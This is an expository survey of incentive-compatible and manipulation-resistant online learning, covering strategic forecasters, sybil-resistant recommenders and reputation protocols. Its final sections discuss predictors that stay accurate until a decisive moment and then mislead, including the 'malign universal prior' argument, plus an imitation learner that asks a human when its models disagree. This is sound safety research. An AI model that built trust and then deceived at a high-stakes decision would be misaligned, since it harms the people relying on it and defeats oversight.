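In Roughgarden and Schrijvers's model, each expert privately believes that an event has probability b and reports a probability p. The outcome r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agent multiplies the expert's weight by a positive factor f(p, r), and the expert chooses the report that maximizes its expected weight according to b. The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss that the best expert's beliefs would have incurred.

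Suppose the agent uses absolute loss and multiplies each weight by 1 − η|p − r|. An expert with belief b expects an absolute loss of

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + (1 − 2b)p.

Expected absolute loss is linear in the report p, so an expert with belief b does best by reporting 0 if b is below 1/2 and 1 if b is above 1/2. An expert who believes 0.49 therefore reports 0. A second expert who is certain the event will happen reports 1. With equal weights, their beliefs average 0.745 but their reports average 0.5, so the agent gets a tie instead of a clear prediction that the event will happen. The polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute loss when Roughgarden and Schrijvers wrote their paper.

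### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule scores a reported forecast against the outcome. It is proper if reporting one's true belief always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. In this model, experts have no reason to lie if and only if the factor f is a proper scoring rule.

Quadratic loss, (p − r)², leads to such a factor. The expert's expected loss is

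b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the loss is lowest at p = b. An expert that assigns probability 0.49 expects a loss of about 0.25 if it reports honestly and 0.49 if it reports 0. The factor 1 − η(p − r)² therefore rewards honesty, and an agent that measures its own performance by quadratic loss can use the standard rule and still have vanishing regret. Experts can't gain by colluding either, because a group's expected total weight is the sum of its members' expected weights, and honesty maximizes each one.

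Bayes' rule can reward misreporting, even though log loss is strictly proper. It multiplies an expert's weight by the probability the expert gave to the outcome, which equals 1 − |p − r|. This is the absolute-loss factor with η = 1, so it rewards extreme reports.

Rescaling the weights reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it, as the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows. Suppose an expert with a tenth of the total weight believes that rain has a 70% chance, while the others together give 50%. If it reports 0.7, its expected weight after the update is 0.113. Reporting that rain is certain raises this to 0.127, but with a 30% chance of losing all its weight permanently. An expert with the same belief but half the total weight does best by reporting about 0.71. In this example, a Bayesian agent mainly encourages experts with little weight to exaggerate.

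### The cost of honesty under absolute loss

If the agent keeps the standard rule for absolute loss, misreporting can make its loss much larger than the loss of an expert's true beliefs. Suppose one expert always reports 0, another always reports 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the agent predicts. After 1,000 rounds the agent has made 1,000 errors, and one of the experts has been wrong at most 500 times. Suppose also that this expert was almost undecided whenever it was wrong, with a belief of 0.49 or 0.51, and certain whenever it was right. Its beliefs then have a total loss of at most 255, about a quarter of the agent's.

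Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduce this factor with proper scoring rules. Their best rule for an agent that must predict 0 or 1 uses the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). An agent that can predict any probability does better with quadratic scores, if it rounds predictions within 0.382 of 0 or 1 to that value. The table gives the agent's worst-case loss over long runs as a multiple of the best expert's loss.

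| The agent predicts | Experts always honest | Selfish experts, proper scoring rule | Selfish experts, standard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 | At most 2 + √2, or 3.41 | At least 4 |
| Any probability | 1 | At most 2.62 | At least 2 |

Some loss is unavoidable because a strictly proper score ranks experts differently from absolute loss. This example adapts their proof to quadratic scores. For 1,000 rounds, one expert reports 0.5 while two others report 0 and 1 and are each right half the time. All three have an absolute loss of 500, but the cautious expert has a quadratic loss of 250, while each of the others has 500. If the cautious expert then makes certain forecasts that are wrong every round, while one of the others is always right, the cautious expert still has the greater weight for nearly 250 more rounds.

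An agent that predicts 0 or 1 can be wrong in all 1,250 rounds, which is 2.5 times the best expert's loss of 500. An agent that predicts the weighted average still loses at least 625, so its regret is at least 125 and grows in proportion to the length of the game.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers conclude that regret cannot vanish under absolute loss, whether or not the rule rewards honesty. Their proof covers rules whose factor f depends only on the expert's own report and the outcome. For rules that do not reward honesty, the proof also requires that each belief has a single best report, and that this report either varies continuously with the belief or does not always rise with it. Hedge meets these conditions.

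The worst case may be rare. In a simulation with ten experts who switched between being well and badly informed, the honest rules lost about 2% more than the best expert after 10,000 rounds and 0.3% more after 200,000, when the standard rule still lost 14% more.

### Wagering for weight

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an expert cares about its share of the total weight, which is the probability that the agent picks it. Doubling every expert's weight would give none of them more influence. Under this assumption, quadratic loss alone no longer makes honest reporting an expert's best strategy under the standard rule.

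Suppose ten experts have equal weights and η is 0.1. One expert believes the event has a probability of 0.5, and the other nine report 0. If the event happens, those nine lose weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore maximizes its expected share by reporting about 0.52 instead of 0.5.

Their solution, Weighted-Score Update (WSU), treats weight as money. In each round, every expert stakes a fraction η of its weight, and those with below-average losses win weight from the rest. If π_i is expert i's weight, ℓ_i its loss and ℓ̄ the average loss weighted by the experts' current weights, the new weight is

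π_i × (1 − η(ℓ_i − ℓ̄)).

For example, suppose three forecasters have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, they give rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and it rains. Their quadratic losses are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64, and the weighted average is 0.2425. With η = 0.1, the weights become 0.510, 0.250 and 0.240. They add up to one without rescaling, so the problem in the previous example doesn't arise. A forecaster's new weight falls linearly with its own loss, and the forecaster can't influence the others' losses. It therefore wants to minimize its expected loss, which under a proper loss it does by reporting its true belief.

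The regret bound follows in three steps:

1. The best expert's weight starts at 1/N and never exceeds 1, so the product of all its update factors is at most N.
2. For x up to 1/2, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². Taking logarithms in step 1 therefore gives η × regret − η²T ≤ ln N.
3. Regret is then at most ln N/η + ηT, which equals 2√(T ln N) when η = √(ln N/T).

For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 303, compared with 107 for Hedge when experts never lie. The gap can be larger under quadratic loss, because Hedge can then keep its regret to the order of ln N by averaging predictions. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a rule that gives experts no reason to misreport can do the same.

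WSU does not contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the two papers make different assumptions.

| | Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Freeman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| An expert wants to maximize | Its weight before rescaling | Its share of the total weight |
| An expert's update depends on | Its own report and the outcome | The other experts' losses as well |
| The main result concerns | Absolute loss, which is not proper | Any bounded proper loss |

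An agent that cares about absolute loss can still run WSU with quadratic loss, and its experts will be honest. But the regret bound then applies only to quadratic loss.

### When the agent sees only one report

Freeman and colleagues also adapt WSU to an agent that sees only the report of the expert it picks. This version, WSU-UX, divides that expert's loss by the probability of picking it and counts the other experts' losses as zero, so each estimate is correct on average. Dividing by a very small probability could make the estimated loss very large, so the agent sometimes picks an expert uniformly at random to keep every probability above a minimum.

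Regret is then at most 2(4T)^(2/3)(N ln N)^(1/3). For ten experts, this bound averages 0.67 per round over 10,000 rounds, which is a very weak guarantee, and 0.14 per round over a million.

Experiments tested both rules, WSU and WSU-UX, on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight competition. Each of the two seasons had 267 games and more than 15,000 participants, of whom 302 and 375, respectively, forecast every game. WSU did almost exactly as well as the standard multiplicative rule, though Hedge did better than both. WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, a standard rule for agents with the same limited information. All the rules received the same recorded forecasts, so the experiments measured how well the rules that encourage honesty performed compared with the others, but not whether people would have lied under the others.

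### Experts who look further ahead

WSU's honesty guarantee assumes that experts are myopic and care only about their weight in the next round. With two experts, the weight at stake in a round is proportional to π(1 − π), which is largest when their weights are equal. An expert who expects to win the next round therefore wants to avoid large changes in their weight before then, and can reduce them by moving their current report towards their rival's. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 gains a tiny amount by reporting 0.699.

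Looking ahead matters much more when a contest has a single winner. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes three people who forecast an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice correctly reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. If the best score wins, Bob or Charlie always beats Alice. She can raise her chance of winning from zero to a half by reporting 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 basketball forecasting contest on the website Kaggle admitted to distorting his predictions.

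One remedy is to choose by lottery. Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed ELF, a rule for forecasting contests that awards one point per event at random. A forecaster's chance of getting the point falls linearly as its loss rises, and the forecaster with the most points wins. Freeman and colleagues adapted ELF to repeated prediction and showed that honesty is optimal for experts however many rounds ahead they look. The adapted rule's regret seemed to shrink in their experiments, but they could not prove that it always does.

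Identifying the best forecaster by lottery takes many events. If one forecaster is perfect and 99 are always wrong, ELF gives the perfect one only 2% of the points on average and each of the others nearly 1%. Frongillo and colleagues prove that the number of events ELF needs to identify the best forecaster grows in proportion to N ln N, where N is the number of forecasters.

### Almost honest reports

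Frongillo and colleagues instead allow small misreports. They call a rule γ-approximately truthful if any report more than γ away from the expert's belief is strictly dominated, meaning that some other report would serve the expert better whatever the other experts report. Under quadratic loss, they prove that Hedge is 4η-approximately truthful for any learning rate η below 1/4. At a low learning rate, one report changes an expert's share so little that the share is nearly linear in the expert's loss.

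This holds even if experts care about being picked in later rounds, whatever their mix of priorities. The agent's regret against the experts' true beliefs is at most 2√(10T ln N). For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0048, so no expert has reason to report a probability more than 0.02 from its belief. The regret bound is then 960, about three times WSU's.

The proof assumes that experts regard events as independent, do not revise their beliefs after seeing other reports, and plan against fixed reports from their rivals. An expert might also spend time searching for a misreport that would gain it weight instead of improving its forecasts. Lowering η further reduces that temptation but makes the agent slower to find the best expert.

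### Exact honesty at any horizon

Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem that the earlier papers had left open. Before each new round, their algorithm, FPL-ELF, goes back over all past rounds:

1. For each past round, it draws one expert at random.
2. It gives that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss in that round.
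3. It follows the expert with the fewest points, after adding a little noise to break ties.

An expert can lower its chance of a penalty only by lowering its expected loss, so under a strictly proper loss, honest reporting is its single best strategy for every future round. This result assumes that each expert believes the outcomes and the other experts' reports are independent from one round to the next.

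Over T rounds with N experts, FPL-ELF's regret is of order √(TN) ln T, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. But the bound also grows with √N. Komiyama and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no exactly truthful rule for such experts can avoid this factor.

Exact honesty could therefore leave the agent more exposed to padding. The 1,000 useless forecasters that multiplied Hedge's bound by 1.7 in the earlier example would multiply FPL-ELF's bound by about 10. For an agent that sees only one report per round, a version with separate exploration rounds has regret of order T^(2/3)N^(1/3) ln T.

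### Choosing several experts at once

Some contests reward a group of forecasters instead of a single winner. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, gave its top 2% the title of "superforecaster" and paid for them to travel to conferences. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) studies an agent that picks m of N experts in each round. If the agent ran WSU with every possible group treated as one expert, it would have to track about 75 million groups to pick five of 100 experts.

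When the agent's loss is the average of the chosen experts' losses, one proposed method adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the m experts with the lowest results. With Laplace noise, whose probability falls by a constant factor per unit of distance, a small change in an expert's loss changes its chance of being picked by a limited proportion, so lies stay small. This guarantee fails with Gaussian noise, whose probability falls ever faster with distance, because an expert who is far behind has more to gain from a gamble.

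With Laplace noise of scale s = √(T/ln(N/m)), an expert's best report is within 2/(s − 2) of its belief. For N = 100 experts, groups of m = 5 and T = 10,000 rounds, that limit is 0.036. The agent's regret per round is of order √(ln(N/m)/T).

Their alternative runs m copies of WSU, each of which picks one member of the group. This makes myopic experts exactly honest but multiplies the regret bound by about √m. It also works when the experts' contributions overlap, for example when the agent needs at least one good forecast in the group. But with the greatest possible overlap, the guarantee compares the agent with only 63% of the best group's total value.

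Sadeghi and Fazel tested both methods on forecasts of the 284 games in the 2022–23 football season, with groups of five, and found similar regret. With 100 experts and so few games, the honesty guarantee for Laplace noise allows reports to differ from beliefs by up to 0.26. The researchers simulated dishonesty by adding random errors up to this limit, which may do less harm than lies that experts choose for their own benefit.

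### Experts who want something besides weight

All these rules assume experts care only about being picked. Commercial weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, and this "wet bias" raises their expected quadratic loss by 0.04 on each day when the true chance is 5%. Under WSU with η = 0.015, 1,000 such days leave a biased forecaster with about 45% less weight than an honest one with the same beliefs. The forecaster may accept the lower weight if it cares more about its viewers than about the agent. An expert who wants the agent to fail will also give up weight to do harm, so the agent needs a separate limit on the damage any one source can cause.

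## A cap on each source's influence: the Influence Limiter

A recommender system predicts what a user will like from other people's ratings, and some of those people may want to distort its predictions. By 2007, companies could pay to have their articles rated highly on the news site Digg. An attacker can also open many false accounts, called sybils, and rate from all of them. In *The influence limiter*, Resnick and Sami (2007) designed a rule that caps the damage each account can do. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, also by Resnick and Sami, contrasts this rule with methods that try to recognize false accounts by their rating patterns. The Influence Limiter works without identifying the false accounts or estimating what share of all accounts is honest.

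### How a rater earns influence

The rule applies to the recommendations made to one user, the target. Every other rater has a credit with that target, which starts at a small value. For each item, the recommender begins with some probability that the target will like it, and the ratings then arrive one at a time:

1. When a rating arrives, the prediction stands at p. The underlying recommender takes the rating into account and proposes a new prediction q.
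2. The Influence Limiter moves the prediction only a fraction β of the way from p to q. This fraction equals the rater's credit, or 1 if the credit is higher.
3. The next rater starts from the resulting prediction.
4. Once the target has rated the item, each rater's credit changes by β × (squared error of p − squared error of q).

A rater therefore gains credit if its rating pointed the recommender towards the right answer and loses credit if it pointed the other way. Squared error is a proper loss, so a rater whose report determines q maximizes its expected credit by reporting honestly.

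Suppose an honest rater and a hostile one each start with a credit of 0.1, and the recommender always proposes the probability that the latest rater reports. The honest rater reports 0.9 for an item the target will like and 0.1 for one the target won't. The hostile rater reports 1 for every item to promote it.

| | Item 1 (liked) | Item 2 (disliked) | Item 3 (disliked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
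| Honest rater's credit | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.154 |
| Prediction after the honest report | 0.540 | 0.450 | 0.438 |
| Hostile rater's credit | 0.100 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Prediction after the hostile report | 0.586 | 0.517 | 0.452 |
| Hostile rater's effect on squared error | −0.040 | +0.064 | +0.012 |

The hostile rater happens to be right about the first item and gains some credit. It loses most of this credit on the second item, so it can hardly move the prediction for the third. After three items, its credit is 0.005 and the honest rater's is 0.191. Without the Influence Limiter, the hostile rater would have moved the last two predictions to 1, for a total squared error of 2 instead of 0.47.

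### The cap on damage

Resnick and Sami call a recommender (n, c)-robust if an attacker with at most n false identities can cause no more than c of immediate damage in total, over all items. The Influence Limiter meets this standard if every rater's credit starts at c/n. The proof takes four steps:

1. Squared error is convex, so moving a fraction β of the way from p to q raises the error by at most β × (error of q − error of p). The damage a rater does to a prediction is therefore never more than the credit it loses, and any good it does is at least as large as the credit it gains.
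2. Squared error lies between 0 and 1, so a rater loses at most β on one item. Since β is no larger than the rater's credit, the credit never falls below zero.
3. Over all items, a rater's damage minus its good is therefore at most its starting credit, c/n.
4. With n identities, the attacker's net damage is at most n × c/n = c.

With c = 1 and n = 1,000, each identity starts with a credit of 0.001. A thousand identities can together add at most 1 to the total squared error, as much as one completely wrong prediction, however many items they rate and however they coordinate. An identity can add more than 0.001 only after it has reduced the error, so it gains nothing by alternating between lies and truths, the strategy the malicious expert used against multiplicative weights.

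A fixed limit on how far any one rating can move a prediction would be simpler than the Influence Limiter, but the recommender would lose more of the useful information in the ratings, because the limit would restrict a rater with a long record of good advice as much as a newcomer.

### What honest raters lose

Honest newcomers also start with almost no influence. Suppose an honest rater moves predictions from 0.5 to 0.9, and the target likes 90% of those items. While the rater's credit is below 1, it grows by 24% after each liked item and falls by 56% after each disliked one. The logarithm of the credit rises by an average of 0.9 ln 1.24 + 0.1 ln 0.44, or about 0.11, per item, so a rater who starts with a credit of 0.001 needs about 62 items to reach full influence.

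A lemma in the appendix to the 2007 paper shows that if a rating would reduce the expected squared error by D at full influence, the logarithm of the rater's credit rises by at least D/2 on average. In the example, D is 0.16, so the average rise is at least 0.08. For the credit to go from c/n to 1, its logarithm has to rise by ln(n/c). The rater can therefore offer only about 2 ln(n/c) units of improvement before it reaches full influence, and the target loses at most that much in the meantime. Bad luck can later push the credit below 1 again, but Resnick and Sami prove that the total loss per honest rater is still of order ln(n/c).

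| Identities n, with c = 1 | Starting credit | Items until full influence, in the example | Approximate limit on the improvement lost, 2 ln(n/c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 62 | 13.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 103 | 23.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0000001 | 145 | 32.2 |

The honest rater waits only a little more than twice as long when the limiter protects against ten thousand times as many identities. But a rater who shares only 20 items with the target has almost no influence in any of these cases.

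### Why a better rule can't avoid this loss

In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) prove that every (n, c)-robust rule must, in the worst case, discard information of order ln(n/c) from each honest rater. Their proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them will be right many times in a row by luck, and the recommender can't tell them from well-informed raters until it has seen enough ratings.

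A simplified case shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the target likes half of all items, and the recommender gives a rater full influence after k correct ratings in a row and none before. If 1,000 sybils guess at random, about 1,000/2^k of them will gain full influence. The next guess from each of these moves a prediction from 0.5 to 0 or 1, which raises its squared error by 0.25 on average. If these guesses concern different items, the expected damage is 250/2^k, so k must be at least 8 to keep it below 1. An honest rater who is always right also has to wait for eight items, and so loses the chance to reduce the squared error by 0.25 on each. With n sybils and a damage limit of c, the wait is at least log₂(n/4c) items.

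The wait grows without limit as n does. A recommender that is robust against unlimited identities must therefore ignore every honest rater, which makes it useless. Something outside the rule, such as the cost of opening an account, has to limit how many identities an attacker can create.

A Bayesian mixture with a trusted baseline has almost the same trade-off. If the baseline has a prior weight of 0.9 and 1,000 outside experts share the rest equally, the experts can together add at most 0.105 nats to the agent's total log loss. The agent's total log loss exceeds that of any one expert by at most ln(1/0.0001), or 9.2 nats, which equals ln(n/c) for c = 0.1 and n = 1,000.

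The mixture's weights must add up to one, so an expert gains influence only at the expense of others. Because the Influence Limiter's credits have no fixed total, several honest raters can all reach full influence with the same target and each contribute what they know, though the target bears the initial loss for each rater separately.

### Damage through other people's ratings

The cap covers only myopic damage, which is the immediate change in the prediction after a rating. Many recommenders combine ratings, so a false one can also change what the recommender infers from later, honest ones. Resnick and Sami note that traders in a prediction market can sometimes mislead later traders in this way, but that the threat is greater for recommenders because their algorithms are often well known. An attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate a rating's effect in advance.

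Suppose the underlying recommender proposes the average of all ratings so far, including its starting value of 0.5. The target will like a certain film, but 99 sybils with a credit of 0.001 each rate it 0. They move the prediction from 0.5 to about 0.455, which raises the squared error by only 0.05, so they lose very little credit. An honest rater with a credit of 1 then rates the film 1. The recommender now proposes (0.5 + 0 + 1)/101, or about 0.015, and because the honest rater has full influence, this becomes the prediction. The squared error is 0.97, compared with 0.06 if the sybils had not rated. The honest rater loses credit for most of this error, which leaves it with about 0.33.

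The harm still has a limit, which follows from the proof of the cap. The changes that all raters make to a prediction's error add up to the difference between its first and last error. Each rater can add at most c/n to the error in total. So if the ratings don't affect the starting predictions, the recommender's total error exceeds theirs by at most c/n per account, counting honest accounts too. An attacker can wipe out the benefit of honest ratings, but can't make the recommender much worse than one that ignores ratings.

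Resnick and Sami leave a defence against such attacks to future work. They also leave open how to combine evidence from several targets safely, and without a method for this, a rater must earn credit separately with every target.

### Christiano's reputation protocol

In a large online marketplace, two people may never deal with each other twice, so they have no chance to build up credit. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) presents a protocol for this situation. In each round, two of N users get a chance to interact, and they do so only if both agree. Each then receives a payoff between −ρ and ρ and sees only their own payoff.

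One of his examples is a community whose members can do each other favours. The giver of a favour loses 1, and the receiver gains more than that on average but sometimes gains nothing. If Bob reports no benefit from Alice's favour, other members can't tell whether it failed by chance, Alice never did it, or Bob is lying.

Ideally, the honest users would know each other from the start and interact only with each other. Under the protocol, their expected total payoff after T rounds falls short of this ideal by at most the order of ρ(NT²)^(1/3). The bound holds however many dishonest users there are and however they coordinate. It holds simultaneously for every group that follows the protocol, so people with incompatible tastes can each benefit from their own group. The theorem requires at least one of three conditions: users can pay each other, only one side of each interaction has anything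 at stake, or the two sides expect equal payoffs when both are honest.

The central algorithm keeps a table of the probability with which each pair should interact, which starts at 1 for every pair. After each round, an online learning method chooses small adjustments that would raise some probabilities and lower others. The proof that this works has three parts:

1. The learning method does nearly as well as if it had used the best fixed adjustment throughout.
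2. The table changes slowly, so if a fixed adjustment would greatly improve the current table, the method would already have gained from it.
3. If a group were doing much worse than its ideal, one such adjustment would be to interact more within the group and less with outsiders. By the first two parts, no adjustment can offer a large improvement, so the group must already be close to its ideal.

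The algorithm doesn't have to identify the honest group, because the argument applies to every group.

When payoffs are equal only on average, the protocol also uses a digital currency to track what users owe each other. In simpler versions, manipulators could hoard the currency until honest users had too little to trade with. Christiano solves this by counting the change in the logarithm of a user's wealth as part of the payoff. A unit of currency is then worth more to a user who has little, so honest users can keep trading and heavy debtors lose influence.

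If each user has k interactions on average, each added dishonest user makes the honest ones lose a total on the order of ρk^(2/3). For k = 1,000 this is 100ρ, ignoring constants. Christiano also proves that no protocol can reduce the worst-case loss below the order of ρ√k, which is about 32ρ here. The Influence Limiter's cap of c/n per identity doesn't grow with the number of items. Christiano acknowledges that his bound per sybil is weaker, a tradeoff for covering users who rarely get advice from the same source twice.

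The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. Suppose half the users are honest, and a favour takes 1 unit from the giver and brings the receiver either 4 units or nothing, with equal chance. Over k rounds per user, honest users could gain 0.5k each on average, while the bound allows a shortfall of about 8k^(2/3) if we set the unknown constant to 1. The guaranteed gain becomes positive only after about 4,100 rounds per user.

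The 2014 protocol assumes verified identities, handles one interaction at a time and doesn't give honest users a reason to follow it. It accepts or rejects proposed interactions but doesn't search for the best one. In the version published as *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016), Christiano emphasizes that the protocol works even if most users are malicious, and that the quality of resources may change over time.

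### When users report false losses

Even if the experts are honest, an agent that weights them can be misled by users who lie about how well the experts did. *Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) gives the example of a merchant who pays for good reviews. The marketplace then recommends the merchant because of these reviews. The marketplace can have low regret as measured by the reviews while its honest customers do badly.

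The aim is therefore to keep the honest users' total loss close to that of the single expert that is best for them. Ideally, each expert would abstain whenever the active user was dishonest, like the specialists described earlier. The agent doesn't know who is dishonest, so for each expert it runs a separate learning method to decide when that expert should be active. This method aims to maximize the expert's lead over the agent, and it learns to leave out users whose reports make a good expert seem inaccurate.

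If a fraction α of users are manipulative and each user makes k decisions, the extra regret per user is on the order of √(kα). For α = 0.1 and k = 100, this is about 3.2, or 0.03 per decision, ignoring constants. The corruption bound of Amir and colleagues would help little here because the false reports arrive at a steady rate, but the new bound stays useful because those reports come from particular users.

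The agent can do better if it knows who is connected to whom, for example on a social network. The main term of the bound then depends on the fraction of honest users' connections that lead to manipulative users. If that fraction is 0.001, the extra regret in the example falls to about 0.3 per user, as long as each user has many connections. Sybils that honest users don't befriend therefore have much less effect, even if there are many of them.

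*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies coordinated users who manipulate recommenders through likes, reviews and ratings. It focuses on safety features such as a "Not Interested" button, which some recommenders use to keep unwanted content below a guaranteed limit.

### Several signals at once

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) considers a network that anyone can join and publish in. It cites John Douceur's result that sybil attacks can't be prevented under realistic assumptions without a central authority to vouch for identities. It also cites a proof by Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman that no reputation rule can resist sybils if it treats all participants symmetrically, though some asymmetric rules can. The Influence Limiter is asymmetric because it measures every rater against the target's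 own ratings.

Prost proposes to give each author several reputation signals and to rank authors by their lowest one, so an attacker who raises one signal gains nothing if another stays low. Suppose an author has honest scores of 3 and 5, and a trick raises the first score at the same rate as it lowers the second. The author can use it to reach 4 and 4, which raises the minimum from 3 to 4. Using the trick further lowers the minimum, as it would for an author whose honest scores were 4 and 4 to begin with.

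This protection can fail when an attacker combines tricks. Suppose a second trick raises the second score by 1 and lowers the first by 0.5. Using the first trick 0.75 times for every use of the second raises both scores by 0.25, and the attacker can repeat this without limit. Prost proves that in a linear model, either some mix of tricks produces a net increase in every signal, or the net gain from manipulation is no larger than the imbalance between the attacker's honest scores. The designer therefore has to choose signals so that no mix of tricks produces a net increase in all of them.

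He applies the theory in MagMell, a design he has not built. New members need others to stake reputation on them and must pass probation. In simulations with synthetic data, networks of false identities, groups of colluding authors and floods of generated papers all lost rank once manipulation went beyond a small scale. But honest authors' ranks also became less closely related to the quality of their work. Critics can stake reputation on a claim that a paper is wrong, but the network seldom had enough evidence to settle such claims.

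## Candidates that mislead only at a decisive moment

A supplier who cares about only one decision can offer a candidate that makes the same predictions as the true model until a chosen round. Before that round, the two candidates' relative weights don't change, and neither the misleading candidate's record nor a probation period would reveal the difference.

Suppose an engineer decides each day whether to open a dam's spillway, using a mixture of two models that predict the chance of a flood if it stays shut. The true model has a prior weight of 0.4 and the other has 0.6. They make the same predictions for 999 days, so their weights don't change. On day 1,000 the true model predicts a 95% chance of a flood and the other predicts 1%, so the mixture predicts 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 38.6%. A flood costs 10,000 units and opening the spillway costs 5,000, so she opens it only if the predicted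 chance is above 50%. She leaves it shut, and her expected loss that day under the true model is 9,500 units instead of 5,000.

When the flood comes, the copy's weight drops to 1.6%. Her total log loss now exceeds the true model's by 0.90 nats, which is within the mixture bound of ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. That bound would be the same if the flood did a million times as much damage, because log loss doesn't depend on the stakes in a round.

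### Could a universal prior contain such candidates already?

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out an argument, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that nobody may need to add these candidates. The Solomonoff prior is the standard universal prior, which favours short programs, applied to sequences of bits. The argument has five premises:

1. The prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe can be shorter than one that simulates a single person, because the universe's starting state may be simpler to describe.
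2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes might be enough for a universe based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.
3. The program must also specify which part of its universe to read out as a prediction. Beings who work this out could take control of the places that are simplest to specify, and so choose what the program predicts.
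4. Some of them would want to influence other universes. They would predict accurately to keep their weight, then mislead whoever uses the prior for an important decision.
5. They can concentrate on cases where someone uses a version of the prior that favours them. Xu suggests that this multiplies their relative weight by between a million and a billion, and that ignoring unimportant decisions adds another factor of a thousand. Together, these factors are worth as much as making the program 30 to 40 bits shorter.

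If the premises hold, such beings may control a substantial part of the mixture when an important decision comes. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes one such decision, in which people ask a predictor what a person would write after thinking for a year in a sealed room, and then act on the answer.

The conclusion depends on how long the malign program is compared with the shortest honest one. If the malign program is one bit shorter, it has two-thirds of their combined weight. If it is ten bits longer, it has less than 0.1%. Xu makes rough guesses about these lengths but does not calculate them.

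Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then starts to mislead need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch isn't written into the program. The program contains only the rules and starting state of a universe, and the beings who evolve there decide when to mislead.

Those beings would appear late in their universe's history, when they might be unable to reach the simplest places to read from. According to Xu, Christiano replies that honest programs have the same problem, since they also need many bits to pick out one person's typing at one time and place. Rival civilizations might also cancel out each other's influence, but Xu thinks a single simple universe could still dominate any given decision, because weight falls exponentially with program length.

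The beings would also need to simulate the people they want to influence. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) objects that the argument works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes much less computing power than using it. A commenter replies that such differences in computing power are common, because algorithms for the same problem vary greatly in efficiency.

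A designer might reduce the risk by changing the prior to penalize slow programs, or by basing the choice of universal machine on detailed historical data that outsiders would need a lot of computation to simulate. Xu considers both promising but can't rule out very fast civilizations or coordination between universes. More data doesn't reliably prevent the problem either. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but long-run convergence still allows a large error in a single round.

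Xu suggests that the argument may not matter in practice, because the prior is so hard to compute. Vanessa Kosoy disagrees in a review published with Xu's essay, and thinks the danger extends to any powerful agent that prefers simple explanations of its own observations and can reason about possible universes. A theory about simulators can explain why the agent sees the world from its particular viewpoint, which the laws of physics alone do not explain.

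In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously because Solomonoff's method does not account for the predictor being part of the universe. He still has many reservations, and a commenter on his post expects the argument to fail once someone formalizes it. The argument remains a conjecture, but Xu's reply about the switch shows that favoring short programs does not guarantee that the favored programs will not mislead late.

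### Acting only on agreement

The engineer's mistake was to average two models that disagreed completely. She could have treated the disagreement as a reason to ask someone. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, build an agent on this principle. It learns to act like a demonstrator, such as a human expert, and its candidates are models of how the demonstrator chooses actions. In each round it does the following:

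1. It ranks the candidates by weight. A candidate stays in the plausible set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives.
3. It takes each action with that probability. With whatever probability is left over, it asks the demonstrator to act instead.
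4. If it asked, it updates the weights according to how well each candidate predicted the demonstrator's action.

Suppose the true model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator opening the spillway, while a copy assigns 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for opening it and 0.1 for leaving it shut, which sum to 0.3, so the imitator asks with the remaining probability of 0.7. It never asks on the 999 days when the models assign the same probabilities.

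The method works only if the true model stays in the plausible set. Let w be the true model's prior weight. The proof that it probably stays takes three steps:

1. After each answer, one divided by the true model's weight changes by a factor of (mixture's probability)/(true model's probability). The average of this factor under the true model is at most 1.
2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. Otherwise, a gambler could profit on average by betting on it.
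3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true model's weight therefore never falls below δw. If α is smaller than δw, the true model stays in the set.

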